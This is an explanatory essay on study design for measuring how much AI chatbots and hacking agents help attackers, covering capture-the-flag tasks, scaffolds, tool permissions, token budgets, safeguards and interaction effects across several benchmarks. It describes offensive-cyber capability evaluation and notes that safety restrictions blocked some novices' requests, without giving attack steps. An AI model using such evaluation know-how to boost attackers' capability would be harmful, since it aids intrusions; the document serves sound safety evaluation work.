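# Confounding by Scaffolding and Tool Permissions When AI Hacking Studies Compare Chatbots with Agents

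## What chat arms and agent arms are

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. Researchers usually assign participants at random to two or more conditions, called arms. People in one arm get an AI system, and people in a control arm do not. Everyone does the same tasks, and the difference in scores between the arms is the uplift. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies. All but one of the studies were randomised trials with at least an AI arm and a control arm, and the median study had 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues admit that "uplift" is a bit of a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.

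In hacking studies, the AI arm can take two forms. In a chat arm, the AI answers in text, and a person runs the commands and reports the results. In an agent arm, the AI runs commands through software, reads the results and continues, with varying amounts of direction from a person. Attackers can use either, so people want to know how much more dangerous agents are than chatbots. But the two arms of a real study almost never differ only in who runs the commands.

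### Control groups, and why anyone runs these studies

Control groups usually have some resources. Some researchers limit them to internet search or other non-AI tools, while others allow human experts or different software. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested 38 novices on eight scenarios, and those with AI coding help got an average of 0.88 steps further than the control group, which had the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 people, also had an internet-only control group, and 5.2% of its AI arm completed the laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of the control group.

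An uplift figure is always relative to a baseline. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of coding assistants. Programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures the gain over the tools they already had. In a comparison of chat with agent, the chat arm is the baseline, so its exact equipment matters as much as a control group's.

Governments and AI developers want these studies because ordinary AI tests leave the user out. A benchmark can rank models without showing whether someone who could not break into a computer last year can do it now. Regulators define the risk in similar terms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors in its definition of cyber-offence risk,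 and it lists human uplift studies among its example methods for evaluating a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, commissioned a trial for the same reason, to find out what AI does for attackers below expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran the trial at the research organisation RAND and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026).

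Developers who sign the European code also commit to testing a model with tools and surrounding software equivalent to what they expect in real use. If real attackers have moved to agents, a chat-only study no longer meets that standard by itself, and someone will compare it with an agent result.

### One task in both arms

Many hacking studies take their tasks from security competitions. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the participant solves the exercise by finding and submitting a secret string hidden in it, called the flag. The participant gets a short description, usually some files, and sometimes a live service to probe inside a sandbox, which is an isolated computer. Challenges range in difficulty from schoolchild to professional level. Researchers like them because the flag makes it clear whether an attempt succeeded.

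Take an easy one: a damaged file that will not open, and a line of text hinting that the flag is inside.

In the chat arm, the person copies the description into a chat window and asks what to do. The model replies with an explanation and a short script. The person saves the script and runs it in a terminal, but it stops with an error because the computer lacks a software library. The person can then paste the whole error message, paste only its last line, describe it from memory or search the web. The model has only the information the person sends. It writes a corrected command, the person runs it and reports the result, and they repeat this until the flag appears or the person gives up. The person also has to notice when an approach is no longer making progress, open a new conversation and decide whether another try is worth the time.

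People run an AI assistant's commands faster and with less thought than they expect to. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) logged how participants used an AI assistant during a 24-hour competition. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they typically ran it straight away and sent back the output, a median of 23 seconds after the suggestion. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought that such users had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

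In the agent arm, software called a scaffold (some researchers write "harness") does that job once the person enters the task. The scaffold builds the model's prompts, passes on its tool calls, manages its context and controls when to retry or stop. It first sends the model the task description and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it in the sandbox and adds the output, including any error message, to the next prompt. If the sandbox allows installs, the model can fix the missing library in a turn or two by issuing an install command and running the script again. This loop of planning, acting and observing continues until the model submits a correct flag or uses up its allotted turns or money.

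How much is left for the person varies a good deal. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, ran a student competition in which teams solved CTFs with AI, and they sorted the entries into three kinds:

- human-in-the-loop, which is the chat loop above;
- autonomous, where people could start, stop and watch the agent but not help it;
- hybrid, where people and agent handed work back and forth.

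They disqualified autonomous runs in which a team member had given the agent a hint partway through. If a researcher reports only that participants "used an agent," readers can't tell whether the participants steered it or just watched, and that could matter as much as the agent itself. Chat arms vary too. The assistant that Tang and colleagues built looked like an ordinary chat window, but it had a set of tools and a searchable store of CTF knowledge.

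### What can differ

Apart from who types the commands, seven things can differ between the arms.

1. The model version. The agent may run on a newer model than the chatbot, or the provider may update one of them mid-study. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse far more requests between the planning of an experiment and the interview.

2. The scaffold. A chat window has a thin one, an agent a much thicker one, and agents differ widely among themselves. Tang and colleagues ran four agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same 17 challenges. The agents solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 of them.

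3. Tool permissions, meaning what the AI may do directly: run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), reach the network, install packages, edit files. In a pure chat arm the AI may do none of this, but the person beside it has a whole computer. The advantage can therefore run either way. One agent in the same study used up its budget trying to launch a program that needed a screen, in a sandbox that had none. Someone at a laptop would probably never have noticed the problem.

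4. Context handling, or what happens to earlier text and tool output once there is more of it than the model can read at once. A scaffold may drop the oldest part or summarise it. In a beginners' track that Xi and colleagues ran, 7 of 18 teams built something of this kind into their agents. In a chat arm the participant does much of this by hand, often without realising it, by choosing what to paste and when to start afresh.

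5. Budget and retries. A token budget is the most text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that a model may read and write on one task. UK AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its estimates of AI hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A person copying text back and forth would need great patience to get through that much. The agents in Tang and colleagues' study had up to three attempts at each challenge, with spending caps on Sonnet 4.5 of $3, $5 and $10, whereas the human teams had 24 hours to divide among all the challenges as they saw fit.

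6. Safeguards. A provider may apply different filters to a chat product and to the programming interface that an agent uses. Even identical safeguards can affect the arms differently, because refusals depend on how a request reads. In Tang and colleagues' logs, 91% of the errors that came from safety restrictions occurred among people new to using AI, and the autonomous agents did not run into the same trouble on the same challenges.

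7. The skill of whoever does the prompting. In the chat arm that is the participant. In the agent arm it is partly the participant and partly the engineers who wrote the scaffold's instructions months earlier. Skill counts for a lot: participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, against 27% for those with little.

The last item overlaps with most of the others. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can, which involves tools and budget as well as clever prompts. UK AISI describes it as "part science, part craft", with methods that transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Two arms can therefore use the same model and get very different performance from it.

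### Why random assignment does not settle the matter

Confounding occurs when two things change together and either could explain the result. If everyone with an agent also has a newer model, a higher score in the agent arm may come from the agent, the model or both, and no analysis of those scores alone can separate the two effects.

In the competition that Xi and colleagues ran in 2025, teams chose their own workflows and models, so the results don't isolate the effect of autonomy. On the same 16 challenges, the 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved 2.7 on average, the two autonomous teams 5.5 and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The autonomous and hybrid averages are fragile because they come from so few teams. A team that can build a working agent also probably knows more about security and software than one that cannot, so Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to autonomy alone.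 Even if the teams had been equally able, differences between their models could have affected the scores.

Random assignment deals with the first of these problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the agent, both arms end up with roughly the same mix of hacking and prompting skill. Any gap in scores too big to be chance must then come from what the researchers gave each arm.

Each arm receives a whole package of software. Randomisation makes the groups of people comparable, but not the packages. For instance, it balances the participants' skill at prompting but not the skill of the engineers who wrote the agent's scaffold, because those engineers worked only on the agent arm's software. A well-run randomised trial of last year's chatbot against this year's agent would give a sound estimate of the effect of swapping one package for the other. It would not show how much of that effect is due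 to the interface, the form (chat or agent) in which a person reaches the model. Such a comparison is bundled, meaning that several features change together and the result measures their combined effect.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) returned to the challenges that chatbot users had struggled with, this time with both newer models and an agent.

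Holding the model fixed removes only some of the confounding. Tang and colleagues gave their agents the same three Claude models that the human participants could use, and the best agent would have come second in the competition. A newer model can't explain that result, but the tools, number of attempts, spending caps, prompts or choice of scaffold still could. If they had tested only the agent whose scaffold solved 3 of 17, the comparison would have looked quite different.

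People who design or act on such a study need to know which difference between the arms produced the result, because each calls for a different response. If the newer model accounts for the gain, chat users will get much of it as soon as they switch models, and restricting agents will achieve little. If shell access accounts for it, tool permissions are worth controlling. If the agent had more attempts, the price of tokens may matter more than the model or shell access. If the chatbot refused requests that the agent's model would answer, the result partly reflects a difference in safeguards, which the developer can change.

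## Deciding which effect to estimate

"How much do agents help attackers?" could refer to several comparisons, and the same people working on the same challenges could show a large effect in one and a small effect in another. The study's designer therefore has to choose the comparison first, and the right choice depends on how people will use the answer.

A little notation helps. Let Y(m, s, p, b, e) be the score that a participant would get under a particular setup, where:

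- m is the model version;
- s is the scaffold, including the way it handles context;
- p is the permissions, meaning what the AI may do directly and what its safeguards allow;
- b is the budget of tokens, retries and time;
- e is elicitation, which here means only the skill and practice that go into using the other four.

Evaluators often count tools and budget as part of elicitation, but here they already have their own symbols, and counting them twice would make the later calculations wrong.

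The interface is not a separate variable because it is a combination of scaffold (s) and permissions (p). A chat window is a thin scaffold with no permissions and an agent is a thicker scaffold with some, so moving from chat to agent changes both s and p. Some combinations also don't exist. A chatbot that can run shell commands is already an agent, so nobody can measure the effect of shell access within a pure chat arm.

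Statisticians call Y a potential outcome because it has a value even for setups that a person never uses. Someone who has solved a challenge in the chat arm would already know the solution in the agent arm, so researchers can't observe both scores for the same person and challenge. Instead, they compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. From here on, Y stands for an average over the people and challenges in a study.

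### Four effects and the decisions they serve

In this table, "agent" and "chat" are each shorthand for a pair of s and p.

| Effect | Subtraction | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole product against no AI | Y(m, s, p, b, e) − Y(no AI) | Whether to release a model or product at all |
| Agent against chat, same model | Y(m, agent, b, e) − Y(m, chat, b, e) | Whether to release an agent when the chatbot is already out |
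| One permission, such as network access | Y(m, s, p with network, b, e) − Y(m, s, p without network, b, e) | Whether to restrict a tool |
| New model against old, same interface | Y(new, s, p, b, e) − Y(old, s, p, b, e) | Whether to put a new model into an existing product |

The whole-product effect is the total help that an attacker gets. Estimating it still requires choosing e, although it looks like the simplest of the four effects. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users can use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after launch, once they had become much better at it. A launch decision depends heavily on the later figure, which a trial with first-time users will probably underestimate. If a developer releases a model's weights, so that anyone can run it on their own machines, it also gives up control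 of s, p and b. It then needs a figure closer to the highest score that a capable attacker could reach with any scaffold. Where attackers already have other AI products, the developer should also subtract the score they get with those to find what the release itself would add.

The agent-against-chat effect suits a company that already sells chat access and is considering an agent built on the same model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar trial in education, by Bastani and colleagues, in which two groups used the same model but one group's version had guardrails that made it offer hints rather than solutions. The hints version improved performance in assisted practice by 127%, more than the plain version did. Since the model was the same, the difference must have come from the prompts and guardrails, which any company deploying that model could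 copy.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving both groups identical interfaces apart from the AI assistance, and not bundling AI with extra training or a better screen layout. This advice makes sense for trials that compare AI with no AI. When a trial compares a chatbot with an agent, the interface is being tested, so everything else has to be identical: the training session, the task descriptions, the reference material and the time.

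To estimate the effect of a single permission, researchers run the same agent with and without it. The effect can depend a lot on the rest of the setup. Cutting off the network may severely limit an agent that needs to install a missing library, but make no difference to one whose sandbox already contains every tool it needs. The effect is also likely to be smaller in a supervised arm than in an autonomous one, because a participant who can download the library and hand it to the agent partly undoes the restriction.

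The effect of the new model differs between chat and the agent, so a company that sells both products needs to know both effects before it upgrades them.

The same guidelines include a template sentence for reporting a result, which is just as useful for choosing an effect to estimate. The writer has to name the people and task, the AI condition, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison condition and the period. With made-up details and the uncertainty left out, the sentence might read, "Among novices on these 20 challenges, assignment to agent A running model M raised the share solved by 15 points, compared with a chat window running model M, over one eight-hour day." If the two conditions in the draft differ in model as well as interface, the comparison is bundled, which is much easier to fix before recruiting anyone.

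### What counts as "an agent"

All four subtractions rely on the consistency assumption that when a person receives a setup, the score researchers observe is that person's Y for that setup. The assumption fails when one label covers several setups that produce different scores, because "the score with an agent" then has no single value.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) uses the example of a hospital with three surgeons. A patient has one potential outcome for each surgeon. If the three outcomes are equal, researchers can talk about "the effect of surgery" without specifying the surgeon. If they differ, surgery is a treatment with multiple versions, and its effect depends on who operates.

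The label "agent" covers different scaffolds. Tang and colleagues' four agents got very different results from the same model, so reporting an effect for "an agent" without naming the scaffold is a bit like reporting a survival rate for "an operation" without saying which one.

Elicitation also creates different versions of the treatment. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* points out that a procedure's name alone doesn't describe what the patient receives, because the surgeon's experience is part of the treatment. A fuller description would be "Procedure A" by a surgeon who has already done it more than 300 times. The equivalent here would be agent A operated by someone who has used it every day for a month.

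VanderWeele and Hernan show that when a treatment has multiple versions, the ordinary difference between the arms of a randomised trial still estimates a real effect, namely the effect of the treatment with versions assigned as they were in that study. They call a treatment with a specified version a "regime" and a treatment with a rule for assigning versions a "policy."

The mix of scaffold versions in the agent arm can greatly change the estimated effect. Suppose that chat users solve 30% of the challenges. Half of the agent arm gets a good scaffold and solves 60%, and the other half gets a poor one and solves 20%. The agent arm averages 40%, so agents appear to add 10 percentage points. If 90% of the arm had received the good scaffold, the average would have been 56% and the gain 26 points, with no change to either scaffold. In both cases, chat users outperform agents with the poor scaffold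 by 10 points. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a treatment can be better than the control on average while some version of the control is better than some version of the treatment.

Providers can also create versions by updating a model partway through a study without telling anyone. If an update reaches every participant at the same time, according to Paskov and colleagues, the comparison between arms may remain fair, but the result describes a system that changed during the study, not any one model. If it reaches only some participants, people with the same label are receiving different treatments. This is a particular problem for a chat-against-agent trial, because a provider might update the chat product but not the programming interface, so that a trial that began with the same model in both arms would end with a different model in each.

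Researchers can't specify every detail of a treatment, and don't need to. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* recommends stating which elements define the treatment and which may vary as they do in ordinary care. In a hacking trial, the model, scaffold, permissions and budget would usually define the treatment. The wording of participants' prompts could vary, as it does among real users.

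### An invented example

In a hypothetical study, researchers test an old model and a new one, each in a chat window and as an agent, with the same budget and elicitation throughout. The following percentages are invented and show the share of challenges solved.

| | Chat | Agent | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| New model | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Gain from the new model | 10 points | 45 points | |

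Researchers who ran only the old chatbot and the new agent would find a gap of 80 − 20 = 60 points. They might then ask how much of that gap came from the interface.

The number of points attributed to the interface depends on whether the interface or the model is changed first. If the old chatbot's interface is changed first, the score rises from 20% to 35%, and changing the model then raises it to 80%, so the interface accounts for 15 points and the model for 45. If the model is changed first, the score rises from 20% to 30%, and changing the interface then raises it to 80%, so the model accounts for 10 points and the interface for 50. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to the same 60-point gain.

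The two answers differ because of an interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Here it is

80 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 35 points.

The agent's gain is 35 points larger on the new model than on the old one (50 − 15), and the new model's gain is 35 points larger as an agent than in chat (45 − 10). The 60 points therefore consist of 15 for the agent alone, 10 for the new model alone and 35 that appear only when both are present. If the total is split by adding one change at a time, the 35 points are credited to whichever change is added second.

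An interaction this large is plausible. If an agent has to get ten steps right in a row, it succeeds about 35% of the time when each step works 90% of the time, and about 80% of the time when each step works 97.8% of the time. A small improvement in the model therefore produces a large improvement in the agent. The same improvement could matter less in chat, where the person may catch some of the old model's errors and may also run out of patience with either model.

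The interaction can also go the other way. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a scaffold that makes the model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. In their coding tests, the same change of scaffold added 13 points for one model and 8.5 for another. The choice of challenges also affects the measured gain. If the new model already solved 90% of them in chat, an agent could add at most 10 points, and a reader might wrongly conclude that agents do little for good models because the challenges were too easy to show a larger gain.

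Economists run into the ordering problem when they divide a total among causes that act together. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Shapley-Owen value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders. With two causes there are only two orders, so the interface gets (15 + 50) / 2 = 32.5 points and the model gets (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5, which add up to 60. The method treats the two causes alike, giving each half of the 35-point interaction, or 17.5 points. This equal split is a convention that the data don't require, and anyone who publishes 32.5 as "the effect of the agent" ought to say so.

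The convention amounts to an assumption about who has which model. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the main effect of one factor as a weighted average of its effects at each level of the other. Equal weights are standard, but others are legitimate. If a share w of attackers would be using the new model, the average gain from the agent interface in the example is

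15 + 35w points.

At w = 0.5 this is 32.5. If nine in ten attackers would have the new model, it is 46.5. Zhao and Ding show how to take the weights from the population to which someone plans to apply the results, which seems better than choosing them by habit.

Most decisions don't require the 32.5-point average. For a company that already offers the new model in chat and is considering an agent, the relevant effect is 50 points. If it is considering building an agent on the old model, perhaps because that model is cheaper to run, the effect is 15 points. If the company already offers both chat and an agent and wants to upgrade the model, chat users gain 10 points and agent users gain 45.

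None of these figures could come from the two-arm study. Suppose the old agent had solved 75% and the new chatbot 25%. The agent would then add 55 points to either model, the new model would add 5 points in either interface, and there would be no interaction, but the two-arm study would still give 20% and 80%. This is why Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at a 2 by 2 grid of models and scaffolds. With human participants, however, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes roughly four times the sample needed to detect a main effect.

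### Attackers use whole products

One objection to separating the effects of the model, tools and prompts is that the separation is artificial. Attackers use whatever agent works, with all three already in place, and the victim doesn't care which component did the damage.

Zhang and colleagues respond to a version of the objection that concerns benchmarks. They agree that in deployment the model and the software around it succeed or fail together, but they hold that anyone who uses scores to rank models has to isolate the model's contribution.

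In hacking studies, the objection holds for questions of total danger. A defender who wants to know how many more break-ins to expect this year needs the whole-product effect, averaged over the agents that attackers actually use. A company deciding whether to release one exact package also needs the whole-product effect. VanderWeele and Hernan make the same allowance in medicine, where a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs the average result of surgery, and a health service can't send every patient to its best surgeon.

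Comparing whole products is misleading when choosing a restriction. In the invented example, attackers with the new agent succeed 80% of the time. If the company withdraws the agent but leaves the new model in chat, their success rate falls to 30%. If it keeps the agent but goes back to the old model, the rate falls to 35%. From the 60-point gap between the two whole products, a reader might expect either step to bring the rate back to 20%, but neither does.

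The objection also fails for forecasts. A whole-product result describes one package and starts to go out of date as soon as the provider changes any part. Someone who knows how the parts behave can make an informed guess about the next package, though the guess will be rough if the parts interact strongly. Some attackers also assemble their own tools, pairing a freely available scaffold with whichever model they can get, and the combination may be one that no company sells and no one has tested.

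Still, the objection helps researchers decide which parts to separate. Testing an agent without file access has little value if nobody would build or use one. A team limited to three arms could give one group no AI, another the new model in chat, and the third the same model as an agent. Comparing these groups would estimate the whole-product effect of both products and the effect of the interface for the new model. This design leaves out the old model, but that omission matters less if the provider is about to retire it.

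## Choosing and fixing the scaffold

Researchers who give the chat and agent groups in a trial the same model still have to pick one agent scaffold out of dozens. Published results differ on how much that choice matters. Changing the scaffold moved scores far more than changing the model did in one experiment, but barely moved them in another.

### What a scaffold does at each step

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits a scaffold's loop into three jobs: building the text the model will read, carrying out the action in its reply, and checking whether to stop. The model keeps nothing between steps, so it can't use anything from earlier steps that the scaffold leaves out of that text.

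Scaffolds differ in the tools they give the model. Some offer a single tool that runs shell commands, and others add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The model loses a step if it writes a call that the scaffold can't parse. Extra tools can also hinder the model. In their paper on disclosing the harness, Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

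When a command fails, the scaffold may pass on the raw error, turn it into a short structured message, or run the command again after a pause. Running it again will get an agent past a brief network fault but not a missing library.

Scaffolds also vary in how much they check. Some make the model review each step or run a test before it submits anything, while others accept any reply in the right format. In a CTF, checking the flag catches a wrong answer but doesn't reveal that the agent damaged a file three steps earlier. Stopping rules also matter, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed command will use up its steps under one scaffold, while another will detect the loop and return it to an earlier point.

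In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also count enforcing permissions and budgets among a scaffold's functions. These are p and b in the notation above, so anyone who swaps scaffolds has to check that neither has changed. *When Agents Fail* matched both across four scaffolds and left the rest of each scaffold as its developers had built it.

### Context handling by a person and by software

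When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, software selects what to keep by rule. The simplest scaffold that Zhang and colleagues tested kept every step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens. The two more elaborate scaffolds limited the text to about 32,000 tokens. They left recent steps intact, summarised older ones, and used a keyword search to bring back the five older steps most relevant to the current one.

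How well the software does this can determine whether the model finds what it needs. In memory tasks set by Wang and colleagues, the agent answered a question about a patient whose history spanned 70 to 100 conversations, too long to read at once. With the same small model, Gemma 4, the agent got 77% right in one scaffold and 49% in another.

In the chat arm, the participant decides what text to give the model. Suppose a command prints 400 lines and the important one is line 212. A novice may paste only the last ten lines because they contain the word "error." An expert might paste only line 212, which could work better than pasting the full output. A scaffold that cuts the middle out of long output could also drop line 212, but it would do so for every participant.

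The participant also remembers earlier attempts when a new conversation clears the model's context, and can summarize them in a sentence. An agent can recover an old step only if the scaffold kept it in a summary, file or searchable record. But people forget, and a tired participant may lead the model back to an approach that failed earlier.

Context handling therefore can't be identical in the two arms, and the effect of the interface includes this difference. Researchers can avoid adding to it by giving both arms the same maximum context length and letting chat users attach a complete terminal log, so that they paste short extracts only by choice. Researchers should also save what participants send to the model. If chat users fail mostly on challenges where they never sent the important line of output, the agent's advantage probably comes from passing on output more completely, and a better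 chat window might give chat users much of the same advantage.

### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models are of similar ability, the scaffold often affects performance on long tasks more than the model does. They tested this with GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems in which the agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests.

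They built three scaffolds. The minimal one kept the whole history, passed on raw errors and never retried a failed tool. The improved one added the shorter context, simpler tool descriptions, structured errors and up to three retries. The full one also checked the model's work at each step, looked for loops and contradictions, and could return to an earlier state. Every agent had 50 steps per task. Each combination of model and scaffold ran twice on all 100 tasks, and these are the average percentages solved:

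| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, averages 18.48 squared percentage points across scaffolds and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. The order of the models also changed between scaffolds. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons in which two models could swap places, and they did so in six.

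The logs give some idea of why the scores rose. In the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something that had worked. The improved scaffold kept their work more narrowly focused. The full scaffold caught failed edits and useless tests before the agent submitted its work. The minimal scaffold used about 109 million tokens, compared with about 70 million for the improved one and 82 million for the full one.

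The gain from better scaffolds looks real, because all three models improved at both steps and the average score rose from 53.2 to 58.0 to 63.2. The ratio of 7.8 and the reversals are much weaker evidence.

Each score comes from 200 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a score of 58% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the gap between two models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. In each of the six reversals, at least one of the two gaps was 2.5 points or less, so many of the reversals could be noise.

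The attempts aren't independent. Every model faced the same 100 tasks, so the uncertainty in the gaps between models is smaller than 4.9 points. But the two runs of each combination never differed by more than 1 point, so the second run probably added little information about how the models would do on other tasks. For that purpose, each score is effectively based on closer to 100 observations than 200, so its standard error is closer to 5 points.

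The small variance across models is another problem for the ratio. If three models were equally good and each was measured with an independent error of 3.5 points, noise alone would produce an average variance of about 8. The observed variance is only 2.37, so the experiment provides little evidence that the three models differ at all. The ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small and uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report ratios of 8.7 and 6.8 for the two runs taken separately, but both runs used the same tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of what the ratio would be on new tasks.

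Both averages also include the interaction between model and scaffold, as Wang and colleagues prove for any balanced grid:

average variance across scaffolds = scaffold effect + interaction

average variance across models = model effect + interaction

For the nine scores above, the scaffold effect is 16.7, the model effect is 0.6 and the interaction is 1.8. The interaction, which includes noise, therefore accounts for about three-quarters of what looks like variation between models.

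The choice of models matters most. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, and three scaffolds that they had designed to be very different. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with an older model that solved 30% of the tasks in every scaffold, the average variance would have been about 187 across models and about 14 across scaffolds. They limit their claim to comparable models and don't present 7.8 as a general figure. A study that compares last year's chatbot with this year's agent is not comparing similar models, so it can't cite their result to argue that the model hardly matters.

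### Experiments with smaller scaffold effects

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a similar grid on 642 coding tasks. They used three models that anyone can download and three scaffolds that developers had already released. One of these, mini-swe-agent, has a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two have tools for reading, searching and editing, and no such limit. The percentages solved were:

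| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. Both shares are small because most of the variation between individual attempts comes from task difficulty and chance. They aren't on the same scale as the variances in the earlier experiment. When calculated as in that experiment, the average variance of the scores in this table is 3.7 across scaffolds and 16.8 across models, so the model still matters more.

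That result depends almost entirely on Inkling. Without it, the variance is about 0.4 across scaffolds and 0.5 across models, which is no real difference. Inkling was the weakest of the three models and the only one for which the scaffold made a large difference. Pi scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower on it than the other two scaffolds did.

The scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Under a tight token limit, its scores in the two scaffolds might have been much further apart.

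*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.6's scores differed by 0.3 points across three scaffolds, and GPT-5.2's differed by 2.2. But GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long in the slowest scaffold as in the fastest.

### Larger gaps and changing rankings

Other comparisons show much larger effects. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a research group at Princeton University, tests models in both specialised and general scaffolds. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of one set of coding tasks in a specialised scaffold and 34% in HAL's general one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. The set has only 50 tasks, but a 34-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

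Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed HAL's results on nine benchmarks to see whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order. With enough tasks, their measure comes down to

agreement = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)),

where V(model) is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds, and V(interaction) is the variation that depends on which scaffold a model has. If agreement is close to 1, a model that leads in one scaffold will usually lead in another. If it is close to 0, the lead belongs to the pairing.

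The estimates ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, to 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they use websites. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On the coding set with the 34-point gaps, HAL had 26 model-scaffold combinations for 24 models, so very few models had run in both scaffolds.

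The choice of scaffold can still matter in a chat-against-agent study even when rankings agree closely across scaffolds. If a scaffold adds 20 points to every model, the ranking stays the same, so rank agreement doesn't reflect the gain that a study of agents is largely meant to measure.

Two scaffolds with similar totals can also solve different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that changing the scaffold has a larger effect on which tasks get solved than changing the model does. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, shows how this can happen. In one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text that the original code printed and 3% from looking at a figure. In the other, the shares were 21% and 31%. In a hacking study, the choice of scaffold could affect which kinds of attack look easy, even if it doesn't change the total.

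The evidence from hacking benchmarks is more limited. *CTFusion* (2026) ran three older models with two agents on live CTF competitions. The models' average scores ranged from 5.1% to 7.1%, and the agents averaged 5.3% and 7.2%, so the agent mattered about as much as the model. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), four scaffolds scored within 5 points of one another on a set of 33 challenges, although one cost roughly a tenth as much per solve as the others. The university competition described earlier, where four agents with the same model solved between 3 and 12 of 17 challenges, suggests that the scaffold has a much larger effect.

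### Why the results differ

How important the scaffold or the model appears depends a good deal on how widely each varies in the experiment. Testing similar models in very different scaffolds, for example, makes the scaffold look more important. When both vary widely, both matter. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. In *MedicalHarness*, which tested five models in five scaffolds, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

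Scaffold effects are also hard to measure when the tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so no scaffold could have added much. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. On one group of difficult medical tasks, Gemma 4 scored 0% or 1% in scaffolds where its scores on the memory tasks had differed widely.

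The scoring rule also affects how much a scaffold changes the score. *BankerToolBench* gives partial credit on a long list of criteria, so an agent that fails near the end keeps most of its marks. A CTF gives no credit unless the agent finds the flag, so a slightly more reliable scaffold can produce a much higher score, as in the ten-step example earlier.

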